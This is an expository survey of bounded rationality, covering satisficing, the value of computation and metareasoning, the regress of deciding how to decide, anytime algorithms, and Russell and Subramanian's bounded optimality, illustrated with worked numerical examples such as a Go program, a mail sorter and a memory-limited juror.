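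In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) illustrate the appeal of accepting a good enough option with someone looking for the longest straw. She can measure every straw if there are only a few, but with a vast unsorted pile she can hardly do better than pick straws at random until one is long enough. To check that a straw is at least 20 centimetres long, she has to measure only that straw, but to check that it is the longest, she has to measure all the others too. If one straw in fifty is long enough, she will need about fifty draws on average, whether the pile contains ten thousand straws or a billion.

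Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, reads Simon as holding that either maximising or satisficing may be more rational, depending on the circumstances. But satisficing cannot guide a choice until something sets the aspiration level. A level that is too low wastes opportunities, and one that is too high brings back the endless search. Russell and Subramanian think that Simon's work helped to describe how real people and organisations behave but never became a general theory of how limited agents should choose. They add that for some problems one can calculate the best aspiration level.

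### When a stopping level is optimal

Suppose the value of each option is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent pays a cost c to examine an option, and there are always more options. If the best option so far is worth x, the next one has a probability of 1 − x of being better, and if it is better, it is better by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

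(1 − x)² / 2

Suppose an agent is examining options whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and it can take the best one it has seen so far, which is worth x. Looking at one more option raises the best value by (1 − x)²/2 on average, but each look reduces the agent's utility by c. The agent should look again if the expected gain is more than c, and stop once x reaches 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, it should stop when it has found an option worth at least 0.8.

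| Aspiration level | Average number of options examined | Average value of the option taken | Average value minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.0 |

A satisficer with a level of 0.8 is therefore also maximising expected utility, once the effort of searching counts as part of the outcome. But the agent can only calculate this level in advance if it knows how good the options tend to be. Otherwise, each option it examines is also evidence about the rest, and the right level changes as the search goes on. The table also leaves out the effort of working out the formula.

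### What a thought is worth

In 1971 I. J. Good defined "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality is the ordinary kind, which ignores them. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually call Good's idea metalevel rationality. A metalevel-rational agent chooses the best combination of computations and final act. In chess, comparing moves is object-level reasoning, while deciding which lines of play to examine and when to stop and move is metalevel reasoning.

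Looking at the sky was worth 0.7 to the umbrella carrier because it could change what she did. A calculation can be valuable for the same reason. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2012), in 1968 J. E. Matheson made this connection and Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search.

Suppose an agent knows that act A is worth 0.5 and estimates that act B is worth 0.45. If it stops now, it will take A. One more thought would show B to be worth either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal probability. If B turns out to be worth 0.8, the agent will switch to it, and otherwise it will take A as planned. On average it will get

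½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65

This is 0.15 more than the agent would get without the thought, so it should do the thinking if the thinking itself lowers its utility by less than 0.15. A thought that could only move the estimate of B to 0.49 or 0.41 has no value, because the agent would take A in either case.

The loss from thinking longer depends on the situation as well as on the computation. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper from 1987, Horvitz (2013) considers a physician who consults a diagnostic program. The program's advice has an object-related value, which comes from better information about the patient's illness and treatment. It also has an inference-related value, usually negative, which covers the delay and any difficulty the physician has in following the program's reasoning. If delay does enough harm, a crude rule with no guarantee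 of a good answer can have a higher expected value than a full analysis.

An agent can't always subtract one of these values from the other. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who developed the theory further around 1990, separated an act's value if performed immediately from the value lost by spending time thinking. As Schut and Wooldridge explain, this separation works if waiting lowers the value of every act by the same amount. But if one treatment works only within the hour and another works equally well tomorrow, the agent has to value each treatment at the time it could give it.

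### Looking only one thought ahead

The value of one thought may depend on what the agent can think next. Suppose two independent thoughts would each move the estimate of B up or down by 0.04, with equal probability. Neither is worth anything alone, because it would raise B to 0.49 at most, which is still below A. But if both raise the estimate, B reaches 0.53, which is 0.03 better than A. This happens a quarter of the time, so the pair is worth 0.0075. The agent needs the second thought only if the first raises the estimate, so it will have 1.5 thoughts on average, and should start if each thought reduces its utility by less than 0.005.

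An exact definition of a computation's value must therefore include the effects of the computations that follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017), following Russell and Wefald, defines this value as the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the utility lost by running all the computations involved. Choosing computations is then itself a Markov decision process. Its states are the agent's possible beliefs, and its actions are the available computations plus one that ends deliberation.

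This process is often too large to solve, so Russell and Wefald treated each computation as if it were the last. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, warn that this shortcut makes agents stop too early even in simple problems. Hay and colleagues prove that it never makes an agent think when it should act. If doing one computation and then acting is better than acting now, an optimal agent will also think, since it could always do that computation and then stop. They also prove that stopping is right if the shortcut would lead the agent to stop in every situation it could reach by thinking further. The search with an aspiration level meets this condition, because once the best option so far is good enough, it stays good enough however many more the agent examines. That is why looking one option ahead was enough there.

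One of their examples shows how much the shortcut can lose. Act A succeeds half the time. Act B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. It can simulate B as often as it likes. Each simulated success doubles the odds that B is the better act, and each failure halves them, so the agent only needs to track the difference between the number of successes and failures. If a real success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.005, the best policy is to stop when either successes or failures lead by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and yields a net gain of 0.032 over acting without simulating. An agent that looks only one simulation ahead stops after the first, because no result of a second would make it prefer the other act, and its net gain is only 0.023.

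The agent with the best policy may have to think for a long time. Whenever successes and failures are equal, it is back where it started, so if it was right to begin thinking, it is right to continue. About one time in 1,500, it will still be undecided after 18 simulations. Those simulations will have cost 0.09, which is more than it would have been worth at the start to know for certain how good B was (0.083). But the agent can't recover that cost, and the next simulation is worth as much as the first. Hay and colleagues show that there may be no upper limit on how long an optimal agent thinks, but that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation, so the average here is below 17.

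What an agent should think about also depends on its other options. In another of their examples, a first act is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent can find out either value for 0.2. If it also has a third act that it knows is worth 0, it should investigate the first. Discovering that the second was worth only 0.25 wouldn't help much, because that would still be better than 0. But if the third act is worth 1, the agent should investigate the second, because it could choose the third if the second turned out to be worth only 0.25.

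### Choosing which games to simulate

Hay and colleagues tested these ideas on Go, using a program that chooses moves by playing out thousands of partly random games from the current position. UCT, the usual method for deciding which moves to simulate, comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler loses money on a bad machine, so bandit methods avoid options that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods also assume that the gambler will play forever, so they have no rule for when to stop.

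The modified program estimated how likely further simulations were to change its choice of move, and used this estimate to decide which move to simulate next. Deeper in the search tree, where simulations serve a different purpose, it still used UCT. When no simulation seemed valuable enough, it made its move and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9 × 9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the original. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were too few, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many.

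The result shows that even a rough estimate of the value of computation can be useful, but not that the program was close to metalevel rationality. Hay and colleagues chose the stopping threshold by trying several values against the same opponent, and they had no better proposal than UCT for the deeper moves.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent can stop thinking early only if its unfinished thinking is useful. In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy worked on what they called anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever someone interrupts them and tend to give better answers the longer they run. One example is a chess program that searches every line of play two moves deep, then three, then four, and keeps the best move from the last search it completed. An algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its answer after each amount of running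 time.

Boddy and Dean's example was a robot courier that has to deliver packages to several places and can improve its route by making small random changes. Suppose its first route takes 60 minutes longer than the shortest one, and each minute of planning halves the excess. After t minutes, the time lost to planning and to the imperfect route is

t + 60 / 2ᵗ

If the courier plans for five minutes, it loses about 6.9 minutes in total. A sixth minute of planning would shorten the route by only 56 seconds, so the courier should set off after five.

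This rule works because each minute of planning helps less than the one before. With the two thoughts about act B, all the benefit comes from the second, so an agent that stopped after the first would stop too soon. Boddy and Dean assumed diminishing returns and proved that, under this assumption, a simple method is optimal when an agent has to prepare for several events at known times. The method works backwards from the last event and gives each slice of time to the problem that would benefit most, out of those whose events are still to come at that time.

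The same questions arise for software that automatically selects and tunes machine-learning methods, where testing a single candidate may take hours. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, mention the tool ML-Plan, which determines when to switch from looking for new candidates to re-examining the most promising ones. They doubt that existing tools make such decisions in a provably optimal way.

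### The regress

To use the rule, the courier needs a performance profile and has to compare what another minute of thinking would gain with what the delay would lose. That comparison takes time. If the courier tries to decide how much time to spend on it, that decision takes time too, and so on without end. Savage saw this problem when he discussed the bet on a digit of π. He asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

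Ortega and colleagues state the objection in terms of what the agent maximises. If finding the policy π with the highest utility U(π) is too expensive, a metalevel-rational agent instead maximises

U(π) − C(π)

where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But one can write this difference as a new utility function, U′(π). The agent then has to maximise U′ perfectly over the same set of policies, and the cost of doing so appears nowhere in the formula. Subtracting that cost only creates a third problem of the same kind. Each new problem is also typically harder than the last. Russell and Subramanian make the same complaint about chess, where finding the best set of positions to examine is often harder than choosing a move.

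Mongin describes a regress in which each level overturns the one before, in a model adapted from his earlier work with Bernard Walliser. A firm's best output depends on the wage it pays. It employs programmers, at the same wage, to find a rule that gives the best output for every wage. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it includes more distinct outputs. At any given wage, the firm can therefore save money by replacing the full rule with a constant one. If the full rule recommends 500 units at that wage, for example, the constant rule is "produce 500 units". But the firm needs a second rule to choose the constant rule for each wage. This second rule also gives different answers for different wages, so at the next level the firm can save money by replacing it too. The series never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

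In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that an infinite regress was enough to refute any theory that intelligent action requires prior planning. Mongin disagrees, arguing that a regress is harmless if, from some level on, every further level leads to the same decision. Whether this happens in the firm's case depends on the costs, and the regress would behave quite differently if the wage didn't affect those costs at every level. He concludes that optimising is sometimes irrational, but calls this an argument rather than an impossibility theorem.

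His example is persuasive about the firm's rules but less so about its output. The constant rule leads to the same 500 units as the full one, so only the method of reaching the decision keeps changing. The regress also matters less when the stakes shrink from level to level. Choosing the planning time perfectly, instead of stopping after five minutes, would save the courier only about three seconds, so it wouldn't be worth spending a minute to work out the perfect time.

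### Stopping without another calculation

People do eventually stop deliberating about how to decide. Lin (2014), in *On the Regress Problem of Deciding How to Decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what would make stopping rational.

One answer is that an agent can follow a rule that takes little computation, without first deciding to. The courier, for example, could always plan for five minutes. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a musician, who would ruin a performance by trying to calculate the expected utility of every next note. Habits and plans can lead to good acts with almost no deliberation, particularly if people dislike changing their plans.

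This rule ends the regress, but it leaves open why the rule is a good one and when the agent should break it. Five minutes of thinking is too long for a courier with one package and too short for one with a thousand. Mongin accepts that a firm could optimise up to some fixed level and then stop, but he considers this a form of bounded rationality rather than optimisation, and thinks it could be grossly inefficient.

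An agent can also learn its rules. It can record how much various computations have helped in the past and use the averages to estimate how much they will help next time. Or it can learn in advance a policy for the whole process of choosing computations. Either way, it can use what it learns in many decisions. If learning a rule uses up the equivalent of 1,000 units of utility and the rule saves 0.1 units per decision, the agent breaks even after 10,000 decisions. The agent still has to decide how long to spend learning, and what it has learned may work badly on new kinds of problems. Tolpin and Shimony point out that metareasoning needs a model of how the results of computations are distributed, which may be hard to obtain.

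Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully grasp its own resources for deliberation. They propose that the agent should pursue its original goal with an anytime method until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. The agent will look to an observer as if it had weighed utability against the resources used in thinking, although it never did. This account suits an agent with an unknown deadline, but it suits the courier less, because the courier chooses when to leave and nothing will interrupt its planning.

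### Lipman's fixed point

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) argues that a limited agent can be described as choosing optimally without contradiction, despite the regress. His example is a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. Like Hacking with the digit of π, Lipman treats both answers as possible until the agent has worked out which is true.

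Lipman then adds the agent's other options. It could test the number on a computer, but it may not know how long that would take. It could buy a book on algorithms to find out, but it may not know whether the book is any good. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, which the agent could try to resolve in further ways. Lipman asks whether this process can reach a fixed point, where the list of options already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options.

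The finite levels are not generally enough. A procedure might compute about the first level, then the second, and so on forever, in which case it belongs to no finite level. But Lipman proves that the construction eventually stops producing anything new if it is continued beyond all the finite levels. The proof assumes a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from a single computation. The theorist carries out this construction, not the agent. At the fixed point, every method of deciding how to decide is already among the options, and the agent takes whichever option seems best.

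The proof rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but it is little help in deciding how long to think. It shows that a suitable list of options exists without showing how to construct it. It also takes as given the agent's impressions, before any thought, of how good each option is, and these may be completely wrong. An agent with an unfounded feeling that testing the number is hopeless will take the $100 and count as having chosen optimally. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself, so some uncertainty always remains.

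### Leaving the problem to the designer

Russell and Subramanian think the difficulty comes from trying to optimise the thinking behind a single decision. If an agent has to find the best possible deliberation each time, it can't justify using a quick rule that is sometimes wrong. The designer of the agent's whole program can justify such a rule by how well it works over all the situations the agent will meet, taking into account the time it takes. This is the idea behind bounded optimality. The agent then only has to run its program. The designer has to prove that the program is the best one and decide how long to spend looking for a better one, which may be harder than any decision the agent will face.

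## Bounded optimality, or the best program for a given machine

A designer who chooses an agent's whole program in advance needs a standard for comparing programs. Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for such a standard in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian defined it precisely in 1995. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of all the programs its machine can run.

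### Feasible behaviour

The definition separates an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. An agent function describes the behaviour. It is a policy that gives an action for every tick of the clock, including ticks when the agent is still thinking and does nothing.

An architecture M is a machine that runs a program in discrete time steps. At each step it receives the latest observation, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action. Each program therefore produces one agent function when it runs on M. An agent function is feasible for M if some program for M produces it.

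With V again standing for expected utility averaged over the possible environments, a perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions:

f_opt = argmax[f] V(f)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best of M's programs:

l_opt = argmax[l in L(M)] V(l, M)

Here L(M) is the set of programs that M can run, and V(l, M) is the value of the agent function that program l produces on M. The formula has no separate penalty for time spent computing. A slow program scores badly because its actions come late.

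In tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer, f_opt always makes the best move in time. Russell and Subramanian say that no program can do this, although a search through every line of play would eventually find the move. The rule "play the best move" is therefore computable but not feasible, since feasibility requires the right answer at the right moment and computability requires only that some program returns it eventually. A faster machine can make more functions feasible without making any more of them computable.

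A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so the number of programs it can hold has about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but because there are finitely many, at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules. There may be no best policy among all possible policies, as with the button that is worth more the longer the agent waits to press it. But a machine with finite memory can count only up to some limit, so among its programs that eventually press the button, at least one waits as long as any other.

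Russell and Subramanian studied agents simple enough for the two to prove which program was best, and did not claim to know the best chess program.

### Three procedures

For example, an agent might face a series of separate tasks and have three procedures for choosing an act. The quick one takes 2 seconds and yields an act with an expected utility of 0.2. The medium one takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. A program is a list of procedures to run in turn, each from scratch. When time is up or the list ends, the agent takes the act from the best procedure it has completed. If it hasn't completed any, it gets nothing.

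| Program | Deadline known to be 6 seconds | No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the agent knows the deadline, it should run only the best procedure that finishes in time. With a 6-second deadline, that is the medium one. If the agent ran the quick one first, the medium one would finish a second too late.

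If the penalty for running time is 0.05 per second, the agent should run only the slow procedure, which has the highest quality after subtracting that penalty. All three procedures happen to yield 0.1 of quality per second, so the slow one stays best until the penalty reaches 0.1 per second. Above that, the agent does better to run none of them.

With an uncertain deadline, it can make sense to run more than one procedure. If the agent runs the quick one and then the medium one, the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, and after 7 seconds three times in ten. The program's value is

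0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The medium procedure alone also scores 0.25, but it leaves the agent with nothing half the time, compared with one time in five for the pair. The slow procedure alone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

These figures apply when a signal announces the deadline and the agent can still act after hearing it. A scientist deciding whether to publish a paper or improve it gets no such warning before a rival publishes. Russell and Subramanian leave that case aside.

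### Finding the best sequence

If a program runs quick, medium and slow in that order, its performance profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 until 7 seconds, 0.5 until 14 seconds and 0.7 from then on. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time up to 10 seconds, the program's value is the area under the profile up to that point, divided by 10:

(5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25

If one program's profile is at least as high as another's at every moment, the first program is at least as good whatever the deadline. The designer can therefore ignore any list in which a worse procedure comes after a better one, because the worse one never improves the answer and removing it lets everything after it run sooner. Forty procedures can be ordered in more than 10⁴⁷ ways, but only about a trillion lists of some or all of them are in order of increasing quality.

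A trillion is still a lot, so Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming, which builds the best long lists out of the best short ones. Number the procedures from worst to best, and let procedure i have quality qᵢ and running time tᵢ. Let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has come by time t, and S(i, t) the highest value of any list that ends with procedure i at time t. Then

S(i, t) = max[k < i] { S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) × (1 − P(t)) }

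Finishing procedure i at time t raises the quality of the answer from qₖ to qᵢ, and this helps only if the deadline hasn't come yet. (Taking k to be 0, with a quality of 0, covers lists that start with procedure i.)

In the example, the quick procedure ends at 2 seconds and is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the medium one runs next, it ends at 7 seconds and adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. If the slow one runs next instead, it ends at 9 seconds and adds only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. No list scores more than 0.25.

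The number of steps is proportional to the procedures' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of procedures. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps. The method slows down if the running times are long compared with the unit of time, but rounding the times gives a good approximation quickly.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the construction on a simulated mail sorter. A machine scans the zip code on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The correct bin is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the machine can also reject a letter it hasn't managed to read. They gave it 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). That is 59 per cent after one second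 and 99 per cent after five. They then compared four kinds of program:

- the best sequence of networks, found by the method above
- the best single network
- a single network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, meant to finish about half the time
- a single network fast enough to finish 90 per cent of the time.

The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7 per cent more on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them. If the next letter arrived early, a fast network had already supplied an answer. The two rules of thumb were less reliable, as the 90 per cent rule did badly when letters were 3 seconds apart or less, and the 50 per cent rule did badly when they were more than 5 seconds apart.

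The score was utility per second. Utility per letter would have favoured feeding letters ever more slowly, since each network would have had more time to finish. The score also combined accuracy, rejections and speed, so the 7 per cent figure does not measure the increase in correctly sorted letters.

In a further test, the average gap stayed at 20 seconds, but the amount of variation around it changed. The sequence performed almost equally well at every level of variation, and its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became less predictable. This is good evidence for preparing answers of increasing quality when the deadline is uncertain. The size of the benefit depends on the assumed accuracy curve, which wasn't tested against real mail in the simulation.

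The designer may have to learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is nearly optimal if the learning goes well. For example, if each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the program loses at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The proof assumes the designer already knows the running times and how likely each deadline is.

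### Allowing for a faster machine

A program that wastes a single instruction may fail to be bounded-optimal. Complexity theorists usually ignore such differences and ask only whether an algorithm is as fast as possible up to a constant factor. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program l meets this standard if there is a fixed number k such that, for every rival program l′ and every large enough n,

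V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

V\* is the program's lowest value across all environments of complexity n, and kM is a version of the machine with k times the speed or k times the memory. The definition means that a constant factor of extra speed or memory would make up for whatever the program lacks. A variant uses the program's average value instead.

The guarantee is of little use if k is enormous. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the corresponding factor for AIXItl doubles with each bit added to the length of the programs it has to match.

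A much smaller factor is enough to handle an unknown deadline. Suppose the designer has a good program for each possible deadline but doesn't know which one the agent will face. The agent can run the program for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian prove that this combined program, which they call universal, is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every deadline at once. If its component programs are optimal for their own deadlines, it needs a machine four times as fast to match the best program for the actual deadline.

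With the three procedures, the universal program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the quick procedure for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and runs the slow one for the 8-second deadline. On the original machine the slow procedure finishes after 11 seconds, so with a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds the program scores 0.16, well below the best possible 0.25. On a machine four times as fast, the quick answer is ready after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. The agent always has an answer at least as good as it would have had from the quick and medium procedures on the old machine, and it scores 0.55.

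The factor of four comes from the doubling. If each run uses its whole allowance, the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. Just before 15 seconds have passed, the longest completed run is the 4-second one, which took slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest completed run gets closer to four as the runs get longer but never exceeds it.

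No other schedule has a better worst case, and *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules do as well. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a forecast of the deadline helps. If the forecast is exact, the agent can time its runs so that one ends at the deadline. That run will have taken half the time available, which reduces the factor to two. But if the deadline comes a moment early, the agent has only the previous run, which was half as long, and the factor is close to four again. If the agent instead knows the probability of each deadline, it can reduce the factor to about 2.77 on average while keeping it to four in the worst case.

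The universal program can't always determine when to stop. If a signal arrives at the deadline, it stops then. If answers lose value with every second of delay, someone who knows the rate of loss has to set the answer quality at which the program stops. This threshold is Simon's aspiration level, but here the designer can set it to the quality that a program built for that rate of loss would reach.

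### The machine and the tasks

The best program for one machine may be a poor choice for another. When the deadline is uniform over 10 seconds, a machine twice as fast scores 0.455 with the slow procedure alone and 0.375 with the medium one alone, which reverses their order. This dependence on the machine seems harmless, because expected-utility theory also makes the best act depend on which acts are available, and a designer can choose only among the programs the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs would often survive moderate changes of hardware.

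The dependence on the designer's beliefs is more troubling. If the deadline is uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, the medium procedure alone and the quick-medium pair are equally good. If the deadline is always 6 seconds, the medium procedure scores 0.5 and the pair 0.2. If it is always 4 seconds, the medium procedure scores 0 and the pair 0.2. A designer with the wrong beliefs can therefore build an agent that is bounded-optimal by those beliefs but fails at nearly every task. Perfect rationality has the same weakness, since it takes the agent's beliefs as given, but a perfectly rational agent would notice the pattern and adapt.

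Bounded optimality also covers programs that learn, provided they fit on the machine, because it is defined by the agent's performance over its whole lifetime. But the proofs so far concern fixed lists of procedures. Russell and Subramanian point out that a learning agent whose program is too small may never settle on one best arrangement, and may have to keep rewriting itself as its environment changes.

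Learning can also change an agent's limits. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* observes that work on bounded optimality usually treats these limits as fixed, although an agent may do better to give up some reward now to reduce them. Someone practising a skill, for example, accepts slow work now to work faster later. Sunehag similarly notes that an agent can do laborious computation once and reuse the results, so its best choice now depends on which later decisions those results would make easier. The original definition can cover these cases if the agent stores what it learns in its memory, but if the agent can buy a new processor, the designer has to include every machine it might acquire in the problem.

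### The designer's search

Finding the best program can be extremely hard even when the programs are tiny. If an agent has only a few possible memory settings, its program is a small diagram that gives an action for each setting and the next setting after each observation. *My Brain is Full* (2013) explains that limiting memory in this way lowers the difficulty of planning with hidden information from PSPACE-hard to NP-hard, where "hard" means at least as difficult as every problem in the class. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) also finds the problem NP-hard, and uses search methods that exploit the structure of particular problems. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011), finding the best small program is NP-hard even if the agent can see the world's full state.

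Allowing programs to choose actions at random makes the search for the best one even harder, but may be worthwhile when the agent has very little memory. Imagine an agent locked in one of two identical rooms, each with the same two buttons. One button opens the first room and the other opens the second, and the agent can't remember what it has pressed. If it always presses the same button, it never gets out in half of cases. If it presses at random, it gets out after two attempts on average. With one bit of memory, it could alternate buttons and would never need more than two attempts. An agent with unlimited memory never needs to randomise in a fixed environment. Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard even for an agent that sees and remembers nothing, although the best single action for such an agent is easy to find by trying each in turn.

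Evolution has to find the programs that living things run. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to find a mind that chooses well enough on average in a given set of situations within a limit on the resources it uses. The paper argues that random mutation and selection can't avoid this difficulty. A program that searches exhaustively for the best act is easier to find because it is short, but an agent running it takes far too long to choose. Rich and colleagues conclude that fast decision methods shift the difficult computation from the agent to evolution rather than removing it. Lowering the standard doesn't solve the problem either, since *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* finds that even guaranteeing minimal rationality would require astronomical resources.

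These results, like those about planning, concern what can be guaranteed in the worst case. A designer can often find a good program without a guarantee that it is the best, and months of work can be worthwhile for a program that will make millions of decisions. The definition is still useful then, because it gives the designer a way to compare two programs by running both on the same machine, on tasks drawn from the expected range, and measuring which achieves more utility. It doesn't specify when to stop searching for a better program.

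### Foolish acts by a good program

The best program may do something that looks plainly irrational in a particular case. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a result by the economist Andrea Wilson about agents with too little memory to keep a tally of the evidence. Suppose a juror hears one piece of evidence at a time and must give a verdict at some unknown moment. The juror has five memory states, arranged in a line from "innocent" to "guilty". Wilson proved that if the trial is likely to be long, the best such juror ignores all but the strongest kind of evidence on each side. That evidence may move the juror one place along the line, but a juror who has reached either end rarely leaves it.

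Suppose two such jurors start one place apart and hear the same trial. The early evidence favours innocence and takes one of them to the end of the line. The later evidence points to guilt, but only the other juror responds to it, so they reach opposite verdicts. A juror who could count all the evidence would reach the same verdict whatever order it came in.

The justification for this program is that no other program with five settings would do better on average over all the trials a juror might hear. Hüllermeier and colleagues compare this to machine learning, where the best rule within a limited class performs best on average but does not give the best prediction in every case. An essay on Edge describes the idea as optimising the algorithm that chooses the action rather than the action itself. Russell and Subramanian note a similar shift in ethics, from judging single acts by their consequences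 to judging general rules. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who examined how a philosophy department selects its doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

This defence shows that the juror is well designed, but not that the verdict was reasonable. Bounded optimality ranks programs rather than single acts, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular act was rational.

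The best program also does not have to behave as if it had one consistent aim. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) conclude in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that the parts of a collective can conflict even when natural selection acts only on the whole.

### What counts as a program the machine can run

"Can run", in its widest sense, includes programs that nobody could know to be good. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine someone without a computer who is asked whether a given number is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. If the number is large, most people would sensibly pass. But if we choose a program after the number is fixed, the best one prints the right answer without doing any arithmetic. Nobody could pick out that program without already knowing whether the number is prime.

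One way to exclude programs that merely contain the right answers is to judge them on many numbers at once. A table of the answers for every number below 2⁴⁰ would take up about 137 gigabytes, so a machine with 8 megabytes has to do some testing. This method works only if the range of tasks is large compared with the machine's memory. An agent built for a few important decisions could still count as bounded-optimal because its program happened to contain the right answers.

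Halpern and Pass instead make the choice of program depend on what the chooser believes about it. They add states in which a program gives a wrong answer or takes longer than it really would, even though mathematics rules those states out. Suppose a right answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and missing the time limit costs 10. Someone is sure that a certain program is correct, but gives it only a probability p of finishing in time. Its expected utility is

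10 − 10 × (1 − p) = 10p

She should therefore run it if p is above 0.1 and pass otherwise. The program that just prints "prime" no longer has an advantage, because she doesn't know whether that answer is right.

The same approach can put a value on information about how to compute something. In another example, a secret is locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, but it cuts the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. This version of the standard suits a real designer better than the original, but it requires assigning probabilities to mathematical facts, which brings back the difficulties about logical omniscience.

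A designer can also interpret "can run" too narrowly. In the mail sorter, the only programs were sequences of 40 given networks, each starting from scratch. A program that let one network build on another's partial results might have beaten every such sequence on the same chip. If all the available programs are bad, the optimal one is bad too. A claim of bounded optimality therefore means little unless it specifies the class of programs as well as the machine.

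### Proofs for richer agents

Russell and Subramanian thought that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs. They had more hope for asymptotic bounded optimality, partly because it allows designers to build large systems out of smaller ones. When one program's output is another's input, the main question is how to divide the available time between them. Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell showed that when the components form a tree with limited branching, the computation needed to divide the time grows only in proportion to the number of components. The result is optimal among the ways of combining those components, but better components might exist.

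Halpern and colleagues extended Wilson's problem to a world that changes. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe act that pays nothing and a risky one that pays in good times and loses in bad times. Times occasionally switch between good and bad, and the agent receives evidence about them only when it takes the risk. Halpern and colleagues couldn't find the best program for a given number of memory settings, but they found a simple family of programs whose payoff gets arbitrarily close to the best possible as memory grows and changes become rare enough. These programs put their memory settings in order. In the lowest setting, the agent plays safe but occasionally takes a risk to see whether times have improved. It moves up after strong evidence of good times and down after strong evidence of bad times.

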